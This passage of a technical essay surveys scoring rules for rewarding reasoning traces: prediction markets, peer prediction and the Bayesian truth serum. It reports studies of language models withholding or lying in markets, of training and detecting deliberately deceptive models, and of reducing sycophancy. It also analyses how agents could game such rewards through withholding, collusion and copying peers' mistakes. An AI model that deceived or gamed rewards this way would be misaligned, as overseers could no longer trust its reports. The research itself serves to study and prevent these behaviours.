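A model that writes the whole trace and receives the full sum would play the roles of both Alice and Bob, so it couldn't gain by bluffing. Bluffing could become a problem if several agents contributed to one trace and each was rewarded for the improvement from its own contributions.

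The simplest protection is to give each trader only one turn. A trader then cannot affect its payment for the previous forecast, so it does best to state its real belief. Ghoneim and Williamson set stricter conditions for their own model of how traders influence each other. The order of turns must be fixed in advance, each trader must report once and influence others only through that report, and traders must expect no loss from taking other people's views into account. They also construct payments that keep traders honest without these conditions, but the operator could lose more. That larger loss matters less in training, where a reward is only a number.

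### Several writers: withholding

Alice can also keep quiet in the first round and disclose her evidence in the third. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, show when this pays. Under the logarithmic rule, a trader's expected payment for disclosing evidence is its mutual information with the outcome, given everything disclosed before. Write *A* and *B* for Alice's and Bob's evidence and I for mutual information. Alice expects I(*A*; *y*) if she goes first and I(*A*; *y* | *B*) if she waits until Bob has disclosed his evidence. The difference is

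I(*A*; *y*) − I(*A*; *y* | *B*) = I(*A*; *B*) − I(*A*; *B* | *y*)

If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, the last term is zero and the difference can't be negative, so going first is at least as good as waiting. In the yes/no question with two writers whose evidence is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, Alice expects 0.193 nats if she goes first but 0.126 if she waits, because the reader has already learned part of what her evidence shows from Bob's.

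If the pieces of evidence are unconditionally independent, I(*A*; *B*) is zero and the inequality reverses. Suppose Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin in private, and the answer is "yes" if the coins differ. Alice's coin alone leaves the probability of "yes" at 50%, so she earns nothing by disclosing it first. Whoever discloses second reveals the answer and earns the full 0.693 nats. Alice therefore does best to wait for Bob, even though the answer depends equally on both coins.

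Kong and Schoenebeck prove that immediate disclosure is an equilibrium in the first case and late disclosure in the second. They assume that traders can hide evidence but cannot lie, and that they announce evidence along with their forecasts. If they announced only forecasts, Alice and Bob would both state 50%, agree, and never find the answer. A written trace can include "my coin came up heads" even when this does not change any forecast, but a step-by-step payment gives an agent no reward for being the first to report its coin.

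The same happens within a single trace if each step is rewarded only for its own gain. If a model has both coin results and reports them one at a time, it gets no reward for the first report.

### Substitutes and complements

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) extends these two cases to a general theory. Pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once the others are known, and complements if each is worth more. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. The temperature and the dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close.

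In every equilibrium, traders rush to disclose their information if it is substitutable in a strong sense that also covers partial disclosures. If it is complementary in the same sense, they delay as long as they can. When the information is not substitutable in this sense, it can always be divided among traders, and their turns ordered, so that rushing is not an equilibrium. These theorems assume that different evidence always leads to different forecasts, so they do not apply to the two coins.

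Chen and Waggoner mostly find that a designer cannot choose a scoring rule that turns the available information into substitutes, so changing the score is unlikely to be a general solution to withholding.

Which case applies depends on how the agents divide the work. If several models each attempt the whole question, their answers are somewhat like repeated measurements of the same thing and may be close to independent given the outcome. If each model reads a different document or solves a different part, that independence is much less plausible. *The Structure of Signals* (Wellman, Hong and Page, 2012) makes the same distinction between noisy measurements of an outcome and observations of the attributes that determine it. It cites a proof that yes/no signals of the second kind can be independent given the outcome only in a very unrealistic case. Such signals aren't necessarily complements,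 but early disclosure is no longer guaranteed.

Between the two extremes, Alice may do best to disclose part of her evidence at once and hold back the rest. Anunrojwong and colleagues study this for two traders and three turns. They compare the market with a simpler game in which Alice must announce in advance the rule that links her first message to her evidence, so she can't bluff. Her best rule in that game is also, up to a negligible error, part of an equilibrium in the real market. If Bob expected a worse rule, she could switch to the best one, and Bob would misread her message and make a worse forecast. Since the two together earn a fixed total, she would gain.

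Anunrojwong and colleagues show that Alice's first forecast in equilibrium can always take the form of an accurate forecast based on part of what she knows. This suggests that she may withhold information, a milder worry than outright lying. Bob interprets the forecast correctly because he knows her strategy, but an overseer who assumed it reflected everything she knew would be mistaken.

Agents that write a trace together needn't compete in this way, because a trainer could give each of them the total reward for the trace. With the two coins, Alice and Bob would then each receive 0.693 nats once both had spoken, and neither would have a reason to wait. But an agent that contributed nothing would receive the same reward, so it would take more training to distinguish the agents that helped from those that didn't.

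### Language models as traders

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested how language models behave in prediction markets. Each market had three traders and three facts, such as whether sales in a certain country would exceed a million. Each fact was equally likely to be true or false, and together they determined whether a company would reach its profit target. The models traded in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds under a logarithmic market scoring rule.

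Galanis chose questions that meet a condition from a theorem by Michael Ostrovsky. Under this condition, rational traders eventually bring the price to the truth in every equilibrium, even if they withhold evidence for a while. The two coins don't meet this condition. The theorem assumes unlimited rounds, so the experiment is only an approximate test.

In January 2026, eight models traded in 3,500 markets. In the first 1,772, the median probability of the correct outcome was almost 1 for the two easier structures, 0.73 for a harder one and 0.5 for the hardest. In the hardest, each trader knew two of three facts, and the answer was "yes" if exactly two of the three were true. To solve it, a trader had to work out what the others would have done if they had seen different information.

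In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the second-easiest structure, the final price was within 0.1 of the truth in every market, up from 69.3% in the first wave. On the hardest, the price came that close in only 16.7% of markets, about the same as before (18.7%). But the share of confidently wrong markets fell from 30.3% to 10.4%, while the share that ended near 50% rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. Developers have since released considerably stronger models, which may do better.

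In half of the markets, traders could also post public comments, and another model judged whether each comment revealed the trader's facts, withheld them or lied about them. Traders revealed least in the first round and became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds in which a market could end. Their incentives don't explain this timing, although it resembles a plan to protect valuable information until the end. In nine-round markets, traders also became more open in round 6, when the trader whose turn it was still had another trade to make. The first and second traders were little or no more open at their own last turns, when honesty could no longer hurt them.

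Instructing the models to maximize their earnings over all rounds made little difference to what they revealed. Telling them the results of earlier markets, including that comments had not affected accuracy, made them withhold and lie more. Galanis concludes that the models didn't reason backwards from the end of the game, which the equilibrium theory assumes they do.

These models had only read a description of the payments and had not been trained on their earnings. If agents that spoke last earned more, reinforcement learning would make speaking last more common, even if no agent planned to withhold information.

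## Peer prediction: scoring a trace against another model's report

The rewards so far all need something to check the reader's forecast against, such as a reference answer, the next word of a document or the outcome of a market. Many questions have nothing to check against. Nobody can look up whether a research plan is sound, and a proof may be too long for anyone to verify. Peer prediction uses another participant's report instead. A writer gets a higher reward when its report makes the other one easier to predict.

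### Why rewarding agreement fails

Economists encountered this problem in online reviews, where a website can't check whether a customer really had a bad experience. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows why rewarding reviewers for agreeing with each other can encourage lying. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and reviewers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A reviewer who has a bad experience will conclude that the product is probably bad, but she will still see a 54% chance that the next reviewer has a good experience. If she is rewarded only for agreement, she does best to report a good experience.

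They solve this by converting each report into a forecast of another reviewer's report and rewarding the forecast with a proper scoring rule. The website turns a report of a bad experience into a 54% forecast that the other reviewer will report a good one, and a report of a good experience into a 71% forecast. The disappointed reviewer also puts the probability at 54%, so under the logarithmic rule she expects to score −0.69 nats if she tells the truth and −0.75 if she lies. She does best by reporting honestly, even though she thinks the other reviewer will probably disagree with her.

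### Two observers of the same question

Suppose two observers each have evidence about the yes/no question with even odds. Each observer's evidence is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the first observer's evidence points to "yes", the second's does too with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, because the two agree when both are right or both are wrong.

The first observer is the writer, and the second observer's report is the target. A reader that trusts the writer moves from 50% to 68% on the report that the writer's evidence favors. If the second observer is honest, the writer's expected information-gain reward is

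honest report: 0.68 × log(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 × log(0.32/0.5) = 0.066 nats

lie: 0.68 × log(0.32/0.5) + 0.32 × log(0.68/0.5) = −0.205 nats

An honest report would receive a reward of 0.193 nats if the target were the correct answer. The second observer's errors reduce the reward for honesty but don't eliminate it.

Miller and colleagues prove this for any number of possible signals, under three main assumptions. The participants and whoever computes the forecasts must share a common prior, meaning they agree beforehand on how likely each state of the world is and how reliable the evidence is. Different signals must lead to different forecasts of the other report, since otherwise the payment couldn't distinguish them. The other participant must also be honest. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, but there can be others, including ones in which everyone gives the same report regardless of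 the evidence.

These assumptions are hard for language models to meet. A reader may weigh the writer's words differently than the writer does, which again gives the writer a reason to exaggerate to a cautious reader. Models that learned from similar texts may also share mistakes. If two models always make the same mistakes, and the reader knows that they always agree, each can score the full 0.693 nats by sincerely reporting the same wrong answer.

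Peer prediction can also reward people for reporting someone else's opinion instead of their own, a problem Miller and colleagues trace to an economic model of "yes men". For example, an economist on a review panel may know what the panel's computer scientists will think of a proposal. If her reward depends on predicting a computer scientist's report, she may report their opinion even when hers differs. Miller and colleagues suggest asking her for both opinions separately. Similarly, a model scored against another model's report may repeat mistakes it knows other models commonly make.

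### Why processing a signal cannot add information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, give a more general account. They propose paying each participant the mutual information between its report and another participant's. The argument for honesty then rests on the data processing inequality. If someone computes *X*′ from *X*, with or without adding random noise, and has no other access to *Y*, then

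I(*X*′; *Y*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*)

Lying, rounding and guessing are ways of processing what a participant knows, so none of them can raise its score. This holds whatever the other participants do, so the guarantee is stronger than an equilibrium. A participant that starts to lie can't raise anyone else's score either.

Mutual information is difficult to use because it depends on how participants choose their reports, which the reader may not know. The table shows the writer's expected reward in the two-observer example when the second observer is honest.

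| What the writer reports | Reader assumes honesty | Reader knows the writer's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Its evidence | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Its evidence, reversed at random one time in five | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| Always "yes" | −0.069 | 0 |
| Always the opposite of its evidence | −0.205 | 0.066 |

The right-hand column is the mutual information. Miller and colleagues' method gives the payments in the middle column because it scores every report as if it were honest. Kong and Schoenebeck note that, even with the baseline subtracted, its payments equal the mutual information only when everyone tells the truth.

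One way to reach the right-hand column is to ask many similar questions and count how often each pair of answers occurs. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that honesty is then the best strategy, assuming infinitely many questions that participants can't tell apart in advance, except that a writer that always reverses its evidence scores just as well. They also prove that no payment can make honesty strictly better than every such relabelling unless the designer knows something about the prior.

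The inequality must be applied carefully when the reports are reasoning traces. A trace helps a reader that has seen the same question by supplying computation, not evidence. If computation can raise the reward, other kinds of processing can too, such as rewriting a weak argument in a more persuasive style.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* that if the expected score is always within ε of the true mutual information, manipulation can raise it by at most 2ε. They acknowledge that this condition is strong, because manipulated texts may be the unusual ones on which a model's estimates are poor.

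They therefore tested scores of this kind on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They made texts worse, for example by deleting every other sentence, and tried to inflate the texts' scores, for example by adding empty filler. Language models acting as judges agreed best with human ratings but were susceptible to these manipulations. Scores based on mutual information resisted them much better.

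*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) scores a review by how much it raises the log-probability of another reviewer's text. The score can also condition on superficial information, such as the abstract of the paper under review, so that a review gets no credit for repeating it. The formula is the same as the information-gain reward, except that the target is another participant's text.

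### A reader between two models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used the same formula to evaluate and train language models. Their method scores the answer of a writer, called the source. The target is another model that has answered the same question, and the expert is a separate model that acts as the reader.

Write *A*ₛ for the source's answer, *A*ₜ for the target's, and *q*ⱼ for the probability given by expert *j*. The source earns

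log *q*ⱼ(*A*ₜ | question, *A*ₛ) − log *q*ⱼ(*A*ₜ | question)

The program adds this up over all targets and experts, and every participant takes a turn as the source. (The main algorithm as printed also pairs each answer with itself, which would reward answers for being hard to predict. The proofs and a second version of the algorithm leave these pairs out.)

To obtain the first probability, the program prompts the expert with three earlier questions, each answered separately by "Alice" and "Bob", followed by the new question and Alice's answer. It then records the log-probability that the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer. For the second probability, it repeats this with all of Alice's answers removed. The expert is not asked to judge who is right. Both prompts include examples of Bob's style, which should reduce the credit that Alice gets merely for writing like Bob.

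The answers include the whole reasoning trace. Qiu and colleagues report typical lengths of 300 to 1,000 words, and note that the reasoning dominates the score because it makes up most of the text. (The description of their experiments gives a limit of 512 tokens, which is only about 400 English words.)

### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior. Participants are honest if they report their personal answers unchanged, whether or not those answers are correct. Under this assumption, it is an equilibrium for participants to answer honestly and for experts to report honest probabilities. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payment.

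The proof first considers a source that changes its answer while everyone else is honest. This leaves the expert with a worse forecast, and the source's expected loss is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. The proof then compares equilibria by applying the data processing inequality twice, once to the source's answer and once to the target's. Distorting either answer can't increase the mutual information between them.

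The comparison requires experts that interpret reports correctly in every equilibrium, as in the right-hand column of the table. The theory meets this requirement by rewarding experts' forecasts with a logarithmic score, but the experiments used fixed models that were not trained this way. An expert might learn from the three earlier answers in the prompt that Alice is unreliable, but the theorem requires it to know her strategy exactly.

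The second theorem lets priors differ, provided that participants and experts draw them from the same population. With enough of both, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount ε by departing from it. The required number of participants, and of experts, is

16(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε × log[(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε + |𝒜|/δ]

Here *I*₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, *L*₀ limits how far two priors can disagree, |𝒜| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If *I*₀ and *L*₀ are each 1 nat, ε is 0.1 nats and δ is 5%, a question with four options requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. If an answer can be any text of up to about a thousand characters, one of the paper's examples, the number rises to about 1.6 million.

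The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so groups much smaller than it requires may work in practice. But the theorem gives little assurance about an experiment with four participants and one expert.

### Retraining a deceptive model

The main training experiment used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy without using the correct answers.

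Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered each question, and one of them had instructions to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about sixty times smaller. The researchers collected 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores, and trained the deceptive model to prefer the higher-scoring answer. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on pairs chosen by a model judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

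This is good evidence that the score can tell honest answers from deceptive ones well enough to be useful in training. Qiu and colleagues also conclude that it is robust against optimization pressure, but the experiment tested this only mildly. The researchers chose the pairs before the training, so the model could not try new answers and discover which ones fooled the expert. In addition, three of the four participants were honest. The same training had little effect on ordinary Llama models, so the experiment shows that the method can repair a model, but not that it can make a normal one more truthful.

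### Why weaker experts can do better

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores distinguish honest from deceptive answers. They used copies of one model as the participants in each test and instructed some of them to give false but very convincing answers. They then removed any passages in which a model admitted to the deception. The experts ranged from 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

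The scores distinguished the two groups better when the participants were much larger than the expert. The method still worked when participants were over 100 times larger. Model judges showed the opposite pattern and did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

The paper attributes this to how much the expert depends on the source. An expert that can nearly solve the problem alone gains little from an honest answer and isn't easily misled by a deceptive one. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so both kinds of answer affect it strongly, for better or worse. This fits the earlier point about computation, since a weak expert has more to gain from a trace that does the computation for it.

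To check whether the score simply rewards similarity to an honest majority, the researchers used equal numbers of honest and deceptive models and, in another test, models from three different families. Weaker experts still did better. They also did better when the deceptive participant was MisleadLM, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive.

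Size is not the whole explanation. In another comparison, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered each question. The table shows how often the honest copy scored higher, where chance would give 50%.

| Expert | Qwen2.5-7B answers | Qwen2.5-3B answers | Qwen2.5-1.5B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9% | 75.0% | 73.2% |
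| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% | 54.2% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 65.3% | 67.1% |

The small experts did well, especially with larger participants. But Qwen2.5-7B did best with the smallest participants in the table, and Qwen2.5-3B favored the deceptive copy of a model more than twice its size. Qiu and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing an expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers, but this means the method still needs some questions that people can check.

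### Where the score and accuracy come apart

Detecting a model told to lie is different from detecting an honest mistake. Qiu and colleagues measured how strongly the scores of individual answers correlated with correctness, for participating models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
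| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The authors attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label, but this explains little of the shortfall and cannot explain the negative correlation. If scores were normally distributed and perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation would still be about 0.8.

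Scores correlate better with accuracy when both are averaged by subject. Across models and subjects, the correlation was about 0.50. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect, from a related result on deception, that models' priors differ less in scientific subjects. Part of the correlation could come from some subjects being easier than others, so the high figures don't show that the score reliably picks the better of two answers to a question. Within a subject, though, models with higher scores also tended to be more accurate.

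The method also depends on how many participants are deceptive. In a test with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants and Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but when two or three of the four were deceptive, the deceivers scored higher. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, the honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

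The researchers also asked whether a participant would have scored higher by switching from deception to honesty while the others stayed the same. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, switching would have raised its score on average, even when most of the others were deceptive. A model's incentive to be honest depends on this comparison, which gave a more encouraging result than comparing participants with each other. But the deceivers followed separate instructions and didn't coordinate, so the results provide little evidence about deliberate collusion. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025), which notes that earlier work on peer prediction typically assumes honest reporting, studies participants that deliberately tamper with the evaluation.

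### Whole answers and single steps

The target is another model's whole trace, so the reward depends on the reasoning more directly than a reward for predicting a short reference answer does. Suppose the target's trace has 400 tokens and the source's trace raises the log-probability of each token by 0.01 nats. The total gain is 4 nats, compared with at most 0.693 nats for making a yes/no conclusion certain when it started at even odds. A source can therefore get a much larger reward by anticipating how its peer reasons than by stating the right conclusion.

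But a true step scores higher than a false one only if it better predicts the peer's text. If the peer's trace contains the false claim that the digits of 391 add up to 12, a source with the same error may predict that trace better than one with the correct factorization.

In slides on their method, Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle to show how a well-informed writer could do better. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The small circle makes four full turns, but most people think it makes three. People who know the right answer can often predict this mistake, while people who make the mistake can't predict the right answer.

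Whether the reward favors the better-informed writer depends on the expert. Suppose the expert initially gives the peer even odds of writing "three" or "four", then gives a 70% probability to the peer repeating whichever answer the source states. If the source has the right answer, "four", but a peer has a 70% chance of writing "three", the source's expected reward is −0.257 nats for writing "four" and 0.082 for writing "three". It could also get 0.082 by writing "four" and explaining that most people wrongly say "three", provided the explanation leads the expert to give "three" a 70% probability. The ideal expert of the first theorem would make that prediction from "four" alone.

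The slides also acknowledge that a participant has no incentive to disclose information that it knows nobody else has. A large and diverse group makes it harder to be sure of this, but the slides describe this remedy and the similar one for collusion as "more like heuristics than robust solutions". An original and correct step in a reasoning trace could therefore earn no reward if it has no bearing on what the other models write.

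Qiu and colleagues compared scores with the correctness of final answers, with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and with model size, which they used as a rough indicator of reasoning quality. They didn't check whether individual steps were true. Larger Llama models tended to score higher, but that could reflect better answers, clearer writing or better reasoning.

Xu and colleagues tested a score that compares texts statement by statement. One model breaks another participant's text into statements, and a second model judges whether the text being scored supports each one. The score then subtracts the support that the text gives to statements from an unrelated task, so that generic remarks earn little. This score resisted manipulation best overall in their experiments. Applied to traces, it would show which of a peer's claims a trace supports. A trace would still earn credit for supporting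 a peer's false claim, and a false step in the trace would not change the score unless it affected whether the trace supported the peer's statements.

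## The Bayesian truth serum: paying for surprisingly common answers

When people are rewarded for predicting a peer's report, those who know that the rolling circle makes four turns may say "three" because they expect most others to. Their single report has to cover both what they believe and what they expect others to write. Drazen Prelec of MIT separated the two in 2004. In his Bayesian truth serum (BTS), each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the other respondents will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the respondents predicted. Nobody has to know the correct answer. Unlike Miller and colleagues' method, BTS also doesn't require the designer to know the respondents' prior.

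### The two scores

Write *f*(*k*) for the share of respondents who give answer *k*, and *g*(*k*) for the geometric mean of their predictions of that share. A respondent who gives answer *k* and predicts a share *s*(*j*) for each possible answer *j* earns the sum of

information score = log [*f*(*k*) / *g*(*k*)]

prediction score = Σ *f*(*j*) log [*s*(*j*) / *f*(*j*)]

The information score has the same form as an information-gain reward, with the predicted share in place of the reader's first forecast and the actual share in place of the second forecast. The prediction score is minus the KL divergence from the actual shares to the respondent's prediction, so it is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

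Suppose 40% of respondents answer "yes", and everyone had predicted 25%. Each "yes" gets an information score of log(0.40/0.25), or 0.470 nats. The other 60% answer "no", against a prediction of 75%, so each "no" gets log(0.60/0.75), or −0.223. The minority scores higher, whereas a reward for agreement would have favored the majority. Every respondent also loses 0.054 nats for the inaccurate prediction, which leaves totals of 0.416 for each "yes" and −0.277 for each "no". Summed over all respondents, the totals come to zero, as they always do when the two scores have equal weight.

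### Why an honest answer looks surprisingly common

People who hold an opinion can count themselves as extra evidence that it is common, so they should expect it to be more common than other people do.

Suppose a large crowd faces the yes/no question with even odds, and each person's evidence is right 80% of the time. A woman whose evidence points to "yes" expects 68% of the others to answer "yes". She also expects those who answer "yes" to predict 68% for it, as she does, and those who answer "no" to predict 32%. She therefore expects an average prediction of about 56% for "yes", below the 68% she expects to answer that way. For "no", she expects 32% of the answers and an average prediction of about 44%.

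Her expected information score is 0.126 nats for "yes" and −0.434 for "no". Alice earned the same 0.126 nats in the prediction market when she disclosed her evidence after Bob. The two match because, in a large, honest crowd, the average information score is the mutual information between one person's opinion and the overall distribution of opinions, given one other person's opinion.

Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium when a large group of respondents share a prior and each opinion is an independent draw from an unknown distribution of opinions. People with different opinions must also reach different conclusions about that distribution. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) recall two situations, identified by Prelec, in which honesty has less of an advantage. If everyone already knows the distribution, a person's own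 opinion gives them no further evidence about how common the opinions are. And if people give the same answer for different reasons, the answer is weaker evidence of what others think. Reasoning traces raise the second problem, because two traces can reach the same answer by different routes.

### Using surprise to choose an answer

Comparing actual and predicted shares can also help someone choose between answers. The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec and two colleagues published in 2017, picks the answer that more people give than predicted. In the rolling-circle puzzle, suppose 30% say "four" and correctly predict that 70% will say "three", while those who say "three" expect 90% to agree with them. The geometric mean of the predictions for "four" is then about 14%, so the rule picks "four" although most people say "three". The rule works when the people who know the right answer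 also know that others tend to miss it. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum*, a page from Prelec's research group, lists projects that apply BTS to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts.

With a single language model, there is no crowd of respondents to count, so Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, used probabilities instead. Goel scores a response by dividing its probability after the question by its probability after a bare question mark. Asked which Dutch city houses the government, a model may favour Amsterdam because it is the biggest city. The division raises The Hague's score relative to Amsterdam's, because The Hague is a much less likely response without the question.

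Goel had GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models choose among given answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. Choosing by this ratio improved accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, though some categories of question did not benefit. These are old models, and Goel acknowledges that the theory of crowds doesn't carry over directly to a model that makes no independent observations.

### Variants for small groups and single answers

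BTS is less reliable in small groups because each respondent noticeably affects the averages. Honesty is an equilibrium only above a certain group size, which the designer doesn't know because it depends on the prior. With three respondents, honesty isn't an equilibrium for some priors.

Robust BTS, published in 2012, makes honesty an equilibrium for yes/no questions with as few as three respondents. The program takes a second respondent's prediction, moves it up if the first respondent answers "yes" and down if the answer is "no", and scores the result against a third respondent's answer with a quadratic rule like Brier's. Suppose the second respondent's evidence points to "yes" and they predict 68% for "yes". The program moves this by 32 points, the most that keeps it between 0% and 100%, to either 100% or 36%. If the first respondent's evidence also points to "yes", the third will answer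 "yes" with a probability of 76%, which is closer to 100%. If it points to "no", the two pieces of evidence cancel and the probability is 50%, which is closer to 36%. The honest answer earns more on average in both cases. The first respondent also earns a separate quadratic score for their own prediction.

The Peer Truth Serum does not require predictions. It pays respondents for matching a peer's answer, and pays more if that answer has been rare on similar questions. Suppose 80% of earlier answers were "yes", and a respondent with evidence for "no" still thinks her peer has a 70% chance of saying "yes". A match on "yes" pays 1/0.8, or 1.25, and a match on "no" pays 1/0.2, or 5. Her expected payment is 0.875 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no", so "no" is the better answer. Honesty maximizes a respondent's expected payment only if her evidence raises the probability of her own answer by a larger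 factor than that of any other answer. Lehmann (2024) reviews the mechanisms proposed since 2004 and suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

### A survey of psychologists

A 2012 survey used BTS to ask people about conduct that nobody could check. The researchers wrote to 5,964 academic psychologists in the United States and asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. The 2,155 who responded also estimated how many of their colleagues had done so. For one group, the size of a donation to charity depended on their BTS scores. The control group was told only that the researchers would make a donation.

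In the control group, 15.6% admitted to stopping data collection early because they had found the result they wanted, compared with 22.5% in the BTS group. For presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it, the figures were 27.0% and 35.0%. Only these two differences remained clear after correcting for the testing of ten practices. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, but too few psychologists admitted to it to be sure of the difference. The relative increase tended to be larger for practices that the psychologists considered less defensible, although stopping early, which they rated as fairly defensible, was an exception.

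This result is encouraging, but it doesn't test the formula. Respondents were not shown how the scoring worked. They were told that honesty would increase the donation and given a link to Prelec's article, and the researchers could not separate the effect of this message from the effect of the payment.

### Sixty-four samples as the crowd

Mytsyk and colleagues used BTS as a reward to reduce sycophancy. Their crowd is 64 responses from one model to the same prompt. Each response contains a reasoning trace, an answer of true or false, and a prediction of the percentage of people who will say "true". GRPO uses each response's BTS score within the group as its reward, so training doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

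To apply the theory, Mytsyk and colleagues treat each response as a respondent whose opinion is drawn at random from the model's belief. The responses share a prior because they come from the same network, but no single response shows how often the others will choose each answer. A sycophantic response repeats the user's view regardless of the opinion drawn for it.

Their first theorem is that the honest prediction scores highest, whichever answer a response gives. With equal weights, this holds exactly in a group of any size because two small distortions cancel. A response's own answer counts towards the actual shares, which favors predicting a higher share for that answer. But its own prediction counts towards the average prediction that the actual share is compared with, which favors predicting a lower share.

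The second theorem compares the expected total scores of honest and sycophantic responses in a large group. If the other responses are honest, an honest response scores zero on average and a sycophantic one scores less. If any share of the group is sycophantic, honest responses score above zero on average and sycophantic ones below zero, provided the predictions account for the sycophancy.

The result holds on average over questions, but sycophancy can score higher than honesty on a single question. Suppose the responses all predict about 50% agreement with the user, and the model's own opinion would agree with the user 90% of the time. Always following the user then has an information score of 0.59 nats, compared with 0.37 for honesty. If the model would agree only 10% of the time, following the user scores −1.61 and honesty still scores 0.37.

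The third theorem shows that when responses coordinate by following the same rule for turning opinions into answers, no rule has a higher expected information score than honesty, although always stating the opposite opinion scores equally well. If all the responses give the same answer and predict with certainty that they all will, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The theorems rank rewards, and Mytsyk and colleagues say this doesn't prove that training will reduce sycophancy.

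### Results on one small model

Mytsyk and colleagues ran their main experiment on SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using 1,000 true/false questions on subjects such as science, health and capital cities. Each question came with a user's opinion, such as "I live in Yangon and Yangon is the capital" for a question about the capital of Myanmar. They used 800 questions for training and 100 for testing. They asked each test question with and without the opinion and counted how often the model's answer changed.

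BTS training reduced these changes from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without pressure stayed almost the same, going from 97% to 95%. The table compares rewards on the same model, prompted to give only the answer.

| Reward | Answers that changed under pressure | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22–23% | 78–80% |
| BTS | 4% | 93% |
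| BTS, prediction score doubled | 2% | 94% |
| BTS, information score doubled | 9% | 90% |
| Information score only | 47% | 49% |
| Prediction score only | 9% | 89% |
| Correct answers | 5% | 95% |
| Peer Truth Serum | 7% | 93% |
| Robust BTS | 33% | 66% |
| Robust BTS with a fixed total payment | 22% | 74% |

BTS did about as well as a reward for correct answers, even though it never uses them. But Mytsyk and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and 4% of 100 questions is only four. The drop from 23% is too large to attribute to the choice of test questions, but differences of a few points between the successful rewards mean little.

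Training on the information score alone failed badly, because nothing tied the predictions to the group's actual answers. Suppose 80% of a group agree with the user and answer "false", when the average prediction was 40%. "False" then scores 0.693 nats and "true" −1.099, so training reinforces the sycophantic answer. The prediction score would correct this over time by moving the predictions towards 80%, where both answers score zero. Without it, the model settled on one answer for every question. When the prompt also asked for a percentage, the model's answers never changed under pressure, which counts as perfect resistance to users, but only 49% were correct.

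The prediction score alone worked well, which the theory can't explain because this score doesn't depend on the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues offer two untested explanations. The training prompt tells the model that it will be rewarded for answers that are more common than expected, which may discourage agreement with the user even when the reward doesn't depend on the answer. Or responses that give the majority answer may also tend to predict the group better, so that rewarding good predictions favors that answer.

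### Why did Robust BTS fail?

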